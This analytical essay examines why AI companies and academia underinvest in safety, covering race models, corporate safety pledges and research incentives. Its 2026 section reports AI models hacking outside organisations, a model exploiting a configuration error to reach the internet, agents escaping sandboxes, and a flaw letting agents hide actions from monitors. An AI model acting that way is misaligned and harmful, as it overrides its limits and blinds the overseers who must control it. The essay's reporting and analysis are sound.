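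*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies companies that can stop for good. If each company can see clearly whether the other has stopped, it knows that its own stop will be noticed and can be matched. When the signals of stopping are very noisy, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. Low trust is worse, because every equilibrium then ends in disaster.

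Information therefore reduces danger in the newer account but increases it in the 2013 model. Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint. The newer account is more realistic because real companies release AI systems repeatedly and can respond to one another. But the effect of information may depend on what companies learn. Evidence that a rival has slowed down makes it safer to slow down too, while news that the rival is only a week behind may make slowing down riskier.

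### What the models leave untested

The models support the claim that competing companies move too fast better than the claim that they spend too little on safety. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever companies do, and Gan fixes safety research at 5 per cent of computing power in the main results. Only the models by Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. let companies choose safety directly, and both assume that more safety means less speed. That assumption is plausible for six months of extra testing before a launch, but less plausible for RLHF, which makes AI models both safer and easier to sell.

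All the race models also assume that a lead is valuable. It may be worth little if customers can easily switch to a better AI system released a month later. Companies' behaviour suggests that they think a lead is valuable, but they could be wrong, and none of the race models includes an estimate of its value based on sales records.

The models also assume that companies understand the danger and calculate correctly, but Trout points to overconfidence in a young industry with many startups. A founder who wrongly puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million may race even if he would bear the whole cost. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would then help less than convincing them that the harm is likely.

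*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to falling behind, as one would expect from the 2013 model when weak teams know they are weak. But the race was idealised, so the result may not apply to real companies, which have investors, regulators and employees who can resign.

### Do customers pay for safety?

People often argue that competition should make AI safer because customers don't want unreliable products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) partly supports this. It considers one supplier that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is harmed. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

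The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower an agency's costs and so help it take business from its rivals, which means part of its gain is profit they lose. Competition for customers therefore increases safety here, unlike competition for the prize in the race models, which reduces it.

The supplier, however, may invest too little in safety training, because the training helps every agency and the supplier can't collect the full value of that help in fees. Frontier AI companies are the suppliers, so this same spillover problem affects them most.

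The agencies' good result also has limits, because spending more than the industry's most profitable amount may still be too little for society. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy's analysis covers failures such as toxic language and bad advice, which happen often enough for businesses to notice and correct.

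*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes a former president of Ford who was fond of saying that "Safety doesn't sell", though one executive's saying is weak evidence about what buyers want. The paper's account of the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, is more useful. The company that ran the plant had cut spending on maintenance and staff training as profits fell before the disaster. Most of the victims lived near the plant and were not its customers, so they couldn't have protected themselves by buying from someone else.

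Trout, like Nielsen, expects markets to discipline companies much less for harming outsiders than for harming their users. Customers may well pay for a model that doesn't invent legal advice. But they have much less reason to pay extra for one that won't help a stranger make a virus, since they would get almost the same protection if only other people paid.

### Can a leader buy time for safety?

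Some people argue that a careful company should race until it is ahead, then stop and use its lead to work on safety. They say that if it slows down too early, a less careful company will take the lead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* accepts part of this argument, warning that cautious developers would give an advantage to unscrupulous ones.

The 2013 model gives the argument some support. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses more safety as its lead grows, and complete safety once it is far enough ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find conditions in which the leader pauses while its rival catches up. But if safety is too far behind, the leader in their model prefers to race forever because it would lose too much by waiting.

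In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the case for racing. They write mainly about states, but much of their argument applies to companies. They present their opponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each side should race whatever the other does.

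They reply that racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even for the likely winner, and makes safety research less likely to succeed. A country that decides to race can also provoke its opponent, so it shouldn't treat the opponent's choice as fixed. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

Their opponents, like OpenAI, also argue that safety research depends on advanced models. If so, slowing capability would slow safety as well, and a year's delay would provide less than a year's worth of protection. This is a good reason to let safety researchers study the best models available, but a weaker reason to build the next model quickly, unless they have already learned most of what they can from the current one.

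The lead also has to be long enough for safety to catch up during a pause. Suppose that safety advances half as fast as a racing company, and that a company races for a year from a point where safety was adequate. Safety is now six months of full-speed work behind and would need a one-year pause to catch up. A rival that started level and moved at 80 per cent of the leader's speed would be about two and a half months behind. If it raced during the pause, it would catch up with the leader in about two and a half months, long before safety was adequate again.

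A company that uses up its lead by pausing for safety also gives up a commercial advantage. In Gan's example, a company one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three when all are level. Investors who paid for that advantage may not let the company give it up. The argument for racing is therefore most persuasive for a company that is ahead because of better ideas, hasn't let its capabilities get far ahead of its safety work, and has made a commitment to pause that its investors can't easily undo.

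## What has happened to safety commitments inside AI companies?

A company can easily promise to fund safety work or to pause, but keeping the promise may become much harder once a rival is close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly kept the commitments that demanded little of them and loosened those that could have delayed a new model. The evidence is thin, because much of it comes from anonymous employees or the companies themselves, and it includes some decisions in 2026 that involved sacrifices for safety.

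### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had already secured. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

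It is less certain how much of the compute OpenAI delivered. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to 20 per cent. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, including requests for the extra capacity that researchers can seek between quarterly budgets. When Leike resigned, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

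OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike on X. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and favoured testing models under development over theorising about later ones. That preference may explain a change of method, but not why the company would refuse a team the chips it had just promised.

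The promise was also hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of chip time by July 2023, the promise would come to 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 200 units a year by the third year, the team's share that year would be 2.5 per cent. OpenAI could also argue that work elsewhere in the company counted, because it had promised the compute to the problem of controlling superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute. But it called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet", which makes the reported refusals hard to defend under any reading of the promise.

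Either commercial pressure or office politics could explain the refusals. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after the staff forced Altman's reinstatement. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then found it even harder to get chips, because it had lost the only member influential enough to argue for them. One source said the trouble had existed from the beginning, which would fit the commercial explanation better. Either way, the team's budget depended on one executive's standing, so the public promise gave it little protection.

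### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine a forthcoming OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That is a reasonable answer for known dangers, since a computer can put thousands of standard questions to a model overnight, but it's less reassuring about dangers nobody has thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

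Anthropic has also given itself more time between tests for dangerous capabilities. Its original safety policy required them every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed the latest round three days late. Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

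Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily, and its explanation is plausible. But a model can improve a good deal in six months, so the longer interval helps only if the tests really are better.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly promised not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

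Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. In remarks to TIME quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made no sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead".

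The race models would lead us to expect this reasoning, and it may well be right. A company that simply wanted to keep selling better models would also say the same thing. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the pledge in anticipation of pressure from rivals.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. For example, its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND has judged that nobody can currently meet its strictest standard for protecting a model from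 the most capable state hackers.

The pledge had never been as firm as many people thought. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how its escape clause widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

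Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though he admits it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Karnofsky is right that the text allowed revisions, but Anthropic benefited from the impression that it was binding itself and, as Williams and Freund note, didn't correct it.

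Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own protection is worse than theirs. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But the policy doesn't oblige it to stop in a close race against careless rivals, which is the case where the race models predict the most danger.

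Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to report regularly on its models' risks and publish a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards. They still worry that Anthropic is largely assessing itself and that other companies will weaken their policies without offering anything in return. They suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which outsiders could check much more easily than a promise to try hard.

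The old policy did change how companies behaved. Anthropic says that, to comply with its own rules, it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons at a reasonable cost, and that it put the full set of safeguards into use in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original. Anthropic revised the policy before it reached the thresholds where compliance might have become very expensive, so nobody knows whether it would have complied at that point.

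### Pay, silence and resignations

Employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason not to delay a launch. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares and a successful launch would raise their value by 10 per cent. She would gain $200,000, but her shares may fall if she finds a fault that delays the launch. A safety researcher with the same shares has the same incentive, even though her job is to look for such faults.

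Promotion may have a similar effect, because managers can see a shipped product more easily than an accident that was prevented. This is a plausible guess, but the records that could test it are private. Anthropic does concede in its 2026 policy that safety work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It hopes that publishing its safety goals will push staff to do the work anyway.

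Equity also gave OpenAI's former employees a reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that until 2024, departing staff had to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company. OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned if they broke the agreement or even mentioned that the clause existed. Staff were told that they would also lose their equity if they refused to sign. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing its paperwork.

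The threat of losing equity can keep employees quiet even if a company never carries it out. Some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their equity, so the small number of public complaints before 2024 is poor evidence that employees were content. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that such terms exist.

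Besides Sutskever and Leike, at least six safety researchers left OpenAI in the months before May 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which suggests that his concern was sincere.

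Resignations are weak evidence of how a typical employee feels, because the most worried people are the most likely to leave. The reactions of colleagues who stay can be more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His reply shows that a senior employee can publicly agree with such a warning and still think it better to stay. If many worried people leave, the company loses staff who might have argued for a delay.

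### Which safety research do companies publish?

A company that funds safety research may still prefer projects that also help its business. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for this pattern in 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and an archive of research papers for work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse. They sorted the papers into categories by reading each title and abstract, and used a language model to check their choices.

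| Kind of research | What it tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test a model for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
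| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make a model report what it believes | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe for theoretical reasons | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
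| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it has bad aims | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback, the most common category, does well on all three. RLHF makes a chatbot less likely to insult a customer or explain how to commit a crime, and much better at understanding what the customer wants. Within this category, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to prefer methods that already work over speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges.

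They expect companies to stay less interested in model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Research on model organisms can involve deliberately building a deceptive model, which could alarm the public, encourage regulation and increase the company's legal liability, because it would have known about the danger. When several companies' systems interact and cause harm, it may be hard to tell whose product was responsible, so each company has less reason to prevent it. Research on safety by design has uncertain, long-term benefits and is unlikely to improve a company's current products.

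The commercial explanation fits the pattern only roughly. Customers would value more honest models, yet only three papers are about honesty. Almost a quarter are about interpretability, even though its payoff is uncertain and indirect. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain them better than profit does. They also didn't score the incentives numerically, so they can't determine how much of the pattern is due to money.

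Papers are also an incomplete record of research. A company may keep a method for resisting attacks secret so that attackers don't learn how to defeat it. The search missed some of DeepMind's relevant work on interacting systems because the titles lacked the right words or the first author worked elsewhere. The count also ends in July 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic was planning to log all its critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for suspicious behaviour, which is close to the category in which it had published nothing.

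### The halts of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps that slowed their capability work. In July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its own models had hacked three organisations, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic stopped its outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, although customers pay for reliability and privacy too.

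OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

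The repairs were useful but may not have been enough. On 22 October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

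OpenAI's decision in late September to halt the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is harder to dismiss, because a company that shelves a finished model gives up sales. OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Self-interest could still explain much of the decision. Few businesses would want an agent that ignores the limits they set, and OpenAI was already dealing with the damage from the Hugging Face attack.

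Most of these steps followed incidents that harmed or alarmed people outside the companies. By September 2026 OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry over the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention to AI risk also rose sharply after Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. The incidents therefore changed the companies' incentives, at least for a while, by making carelessness riskier for them. This fits Nielsen's account of market-supplied safety, but it gives less reason to expect restraint over a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

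Anthropic's decision on 30 November to delay its next model is a better test, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it. The company postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

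The delay came 11 days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. Postponing its next product so soon afterward suggests that the company wasn't trying only to please its new shareholders. But it already had their money, and some of the new security work makes its trade secrets harder to steal as well as its models. The company could also continue capability work during the six weeks without pre-training by using its chips to improve the models it already has.

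Anthropic's other choices are mixed evidence of its commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed the company's $500 billion in deals for computing power, its heavy spending on automating AI research and its abandoned pledge. Amodei replied with his own list of costly choices, including delaying an earlier model called Mythos, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He acknowledged that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

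Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The company may face a harder choice in January. If a rival has released a better model by then and Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready, it will have to decide whether to wait longer without a public incident to justify the delay.

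## Why do universities and funders reward performance gains more than safety?

Universities and charities don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than companies to race. But they have to choose between researchers whose work they can't fully judge, so they rely on things they can count, such as publications, citations and scores on standard tests. Performance gains are easy to show with these measures, and so is some safety work, but research on a failure that may happen once in ten years, or never, usually isn't.

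### Paying for measurable work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the problem in 1991 with a model in which an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure the results of only one. On a fixed salary, the worker would do some of each, because people like their work up to a point. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, she puts more effort into it and, because effort is tiring, less into the other.

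Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours a week trying to beat the record on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, and 10 hours studying a rare failure that could let a model escape its operators' control. Her university then starts promoting people for benchmark records, and she shifts to 14 hours on the benchmark and 8 on the rare failure. She works two hours longer and publishes more, so the policy looks like a success. But if an hour of her safety work is worth more than twice as much as an hour on the benchmark, the two hours of safety work she gave up outweigh the four benchmark hours she added, and the policy has done harm.

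Holmström and Milgrom worked out the best size for the bonus. In simplified notation, it is

b = (B − kS)/(1 + N).

B is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, S is the value of an extra hour on the other task, and k is how many hours of the other task each extra measured hour displaces. N is larger when luck affects the measured result more and when the worker is more averse to risk. In the example, k is 0.5. If B is $100, S is $150 and luck doesn't affect the result (N = 0), the best bonus is $25 an hour. If S is $200, the best bonus is zero, even though an hour of benchmark work is worth $100.

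A university could also try to measure safety, for instance by counting how often a model refuses dangerous requests. This helps if the measure is good, but a researcher whose promotion depends on refusal rates has a new reason to neglect any failure the refusal test misses. Holmström and Milgrom also showed that it can be better to give the tasks to different people and pay a fixed salary for the one that is hard to measure.

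The example assumes that researchers respond to rewards, but many people choose safety research because they care about it. Universities can still change a field through their hiring decisions, even if no researcher changes her behaviour.

### How careless methods spread

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath (2016) modelled this process in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*. Their simulated laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false results, and the more careful ones finish fewer studies. Laboratories that publish more also train more future laboratory heads, who copy their methods with small random changes. Over many generations, effort falls and false findings become more common, even though no laboratory cheats. Repeating other laboratories' studies slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

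Suppose that one idea in ten is true. A careful laboratory tests 10 ideas a year and confirms 80 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. It publishes an average of 1.25 positive findings a year, of which 36 per cent are wrong. A hasty laboratory tests 20 ideas a year and confirms 80 per cent of the true ones and 40 per cent of the false ones. It averages 8.8 positive findings a year, of which 82 per cent are wrong. If universities hire from the laboratory with the longer list of publications, they will mostly hire people trained in hasty methods.

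This mechanism probably harms safety research more than capability research. If a paper claims that a new method makes models faster, engineers can try it the next day and will drop it if it fails. But a method meant to prevent a rare disaster may appear to work for years even if it doesn't, because the disaster was unlikely anyway.

### What the published record shows

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading AI conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They labelled the sentences that gave reasons for the work or praised its results. Nearly all the papers cited performance as a reason for the work or a strength of its results. Only 15 per cent explained how the project met a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed how it might do harm.

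Highly cited papers are good evidence of what a field rewards, but the sample ends in 2019, before language models made safety a common subject. A paper can also improve safety without mentioning it, for example by making a medical system more accurate, and researchers may leave out possible harms because nobody expects a technical paper to discuss them.

The field of AI security allows a more direct comparison, because its researchers can either find ways to attack AI systems or build defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the works cited in 16 surveys of parts of the field into attacks and defences, using title, context and, where necessary, abstract. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys that allowed a comparison, the average ratio was 2.15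 to 1.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which surveys the sample includes. One survey, on attacks by people who can't see inside the model, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Adding up the surveys' counts without removing duplicates gives a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out the first survey lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out only the second raises it to 1.92. The finding that attack papers outnumber defence papers is more reliable than the exact ratio, since most of the 16 surveys cite more attacks than defences.

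The differences between conferences are better evidence about incentives. Attacks outnumbered defences by 2.1 to 1 at security conferences, but only by 1.12 to 1 at AI conferences. NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that Birhane and colleagues studied, had slightly more defences than attacks, while three leading computer-vision conferences had between 4.6 and 17 attacks for every defence. If attacks were more common only because defence is harder, these ratios would vary less. Reviewers' habits probably explain some of the variation, although the conferences also cover different problems.

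Zhang suggests several reasons why attacks are easier to publish than defences. An attack only has to break one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models much worse. Every new model gives attackers a fresh target. A university team can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but fixing the weakness may require new hardware or changes to a company's product. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so published papers understate how much defence work exists.

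Research on attacks and research on defences both count broadly as safety work, so the study doesn't compare safety with capability. It suggests that even safety researchers earn more credit for demonstrating a striking attack than for producing a lasting fix. A young field may also need attack papers, since nobody can defend against an unknown threat. Zhang accepts this explanation for some subjects but doubts that it accounts for the whole pattern, because the gap widened between 2017 and 2022 as the field matured.

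Zhang proposes, in general terms, more public research on defences, more realistic tests of them, and more support for putting them to use. Support for using them may matter most, because a defence that slows a product or requires new hardware protects nobody until a company adopts it. Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers, and leaves the design of better incentives to future work.

Researchers have described in interviews how such incentives feel. Between March and August 2025, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 people, mostly academics, who build AI for groups such as homeless people and poor farmers (*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, 2026). One said that a doctoral student on such a project might spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while the student's peers could publish about three papers a year. Another said they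 had needed to "smuggle" field work into papers on new methods and add technical improvements that "really were not that useful".

These researchers don't work on AI safety, and Majumdar and colleagues recruited only people who had published papers, which leaves out anyone who gave up early. The study also had no comparison group of capability researchers. But a student who spends a year making a safety monitor work in a real company faces much the same problem, because most of the benefit goes to people who won't review her thesis.

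### Automated papers and automated reviews

AI may strengthen the pressure to please reviewers. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a research community in which authors can either explore uncertain questions or write whatever is most likely to be accepted. Reviewers can either check papers carefully or judge them by superficial signs of quality.

Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are superficial. An author gains α + βy by writing for acceptance instead of exploring, and a reviewer gains γ + κx by skimming instead of checking. In the main case, α and γ are negative, so authors do better by exploring and reviewers do better by checking when everyone else is careful. But β and κ are positive and large enough to outweigh α and γ when x and y are high. Superficial reviews then make writing for acceptance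 more rewarding, and the resulting increase in papers makes careful review more of a burden.

With α = −2 and β = 5, authors do better by writing for acceptance once more than 40 per cent of reviews are superficial. With γ = −3 and κ = 6, reviewers do better by skimming once more than half of authors write for acceptance. A community settles into careful habits if it is below both thresholds and careless ones if it is above both. In a careless community, an author who starts to explore gets little credit from superficial reviewers, and a reviewer who starts to check carefully only gives herself more work. If AI makes it easier to write for acceptance, raising α to −1, the first threshold falls from 40 to 20 per cent.

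Liu and colleagues also use illustrative numbers, so nobody knows which side of the thresholds AI research is on. But the earlier experiments they review give some reason for concern. In one, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of papers that AI agents had fabricated without running any experiments. In another, an auditor detected hidden problems with 53.7 per cent accuracy when given only the finished manuscripts, and 81.5 per cent when also given records of the work. In 2026, ICLR, another leading AI conference, had to organise 76,139 reviews of 19,525 submissions.

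The model treats all uncertain questions alike, so it would also put unusual ideas for making AI faster at a disadvantage. Work on failures that nobody has seen would be hurt most, but routine safety papers might even do well, since an AI agent can easily test a familiar AI model on a familiar list of dangerous questions and report a small improvement.

### Signs that academia values safety

It isn't clear that safety researchers lack recognition. ETO found in 2024 that articles on AI safety attracted more citations on average than AI articles in general, which suggests that academics don't ignore the subject. But a few famous papers can raise an average a great deal, and ETO counts popular subjects such as fairness as safety. The average is therefore little evidence of how many citations a typical paper on loss of control would get.

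Much ordinary academic research may also help with safety without being called safety research, as Gavin Leech argued in a 2020 forum post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. For example, if 100,000 academics work on AI and 1 per cent of their effort is useful for safety, they contribute as much as 1,000 full-time safety researchers. That is more than the 620 technical safety researchers in the 2025 Effective Altruism Forum count. However, the 1 per cent is an assumption, and much of this work may address problems that companies would have solved anyway for commercial reasons.

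Even if Leech is right, universities may reward safety too little, because a large field can produce a lot of useful work by accident. A better test would be whether moving from capability to safety work damages a researcher's career. One could follow pairs of doctoral students with similar records, where one student in each pair switches, and compare their publications, grants and jobs ten years later. None of the studies of academic incentives described here did this.

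Prestige may already be shifting toward safety work. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is founding an institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and reach 30 to 100 by September 2027. Joining such a project would once have hurt a young mathematician's prospects, but it could now earn her a recommendation from a famous colleague.

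### Who pays for safety research?

Governments and charities could correct these incentives by funding the work that universities undervalue, but they spend far less than investors put into AI companies. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Canada's 2024 budget gave its own institute C$50 million over five years.

Philanthropic funding is larger. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) also puts the total at hundreds of millions of dollars and expects it to pass $1 billion soon.

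Anthropic's stock market debut and a private sale of shares together brought in about $107 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). At the present rate, Western donors would need about 180 to 430 years to give that much to AI safety.

The comparison overstates the gap between safety and capability funding, because investors' money pays for everything a company does, including safety. If Anthropic spent 1 per cent of the new money on safety, it would spend about $1.1 billion, more than philanthropists give to safety in a year. Investors may therefore already be the largest funders of safety research. But they buy shares to make a profit, and the company decides which safety research to do, so their money is least likely to fund topics that companies have reason to avoid.

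Legal experts told NPR that the demands of a stock market listing could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. As a safeguard, Anthropic has a trust that can appoint four of its seven directors. But the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School points out that founders and employees could side against the trust in a dispute over safety.

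### How the terms of a grant steer research

The way money reaches researchers also affects what they study. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. If 45 of them give away $450 million a year, each is responsible for an average of $10 million. A grantmaker can save time by making one grant of $5 million instead of fifty of $100,000, which favours organisations that already have managers and accountants. Such a small group of grantmakers may also share blind spots. But Hazell says that grantmakers do much more than read applications, and that they look for people to found new organisations.

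Reviewers of grant applications may be wary of new ideas. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers were randomly assigned proposals and gave lower scores to highly novel ones. But they also cite a study of 139 Austrian proposals in which people, unlike an AI model, were more likely to select proposals that human judges rated as novel. If funders use AI for more of the first reading, they could overlook some unusual safety projects.

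Short grants add to the pressure to work on performance. A researcher with one year of funding needs a result before her next application, so she has good reason to choose a question she is sure to answer. A new score on an existing test fits that timetable, while a search for a rare failure may leave her with nothing to report, even if she did it well.

Rare failures are also expensive to study because researchers have to run a model many times to see one. Suppose a model sabotages its task once in a million attempts, and each attempt costs $1 in computing time. A researcher needs about 3 million attempts, costing $3 million, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the sabotage at least once. With $50,000, her chance is about 5 per cent. By contrast, a few thousand attempts would clearly show an improvement in a model's test score from 70 to 75 per cent.

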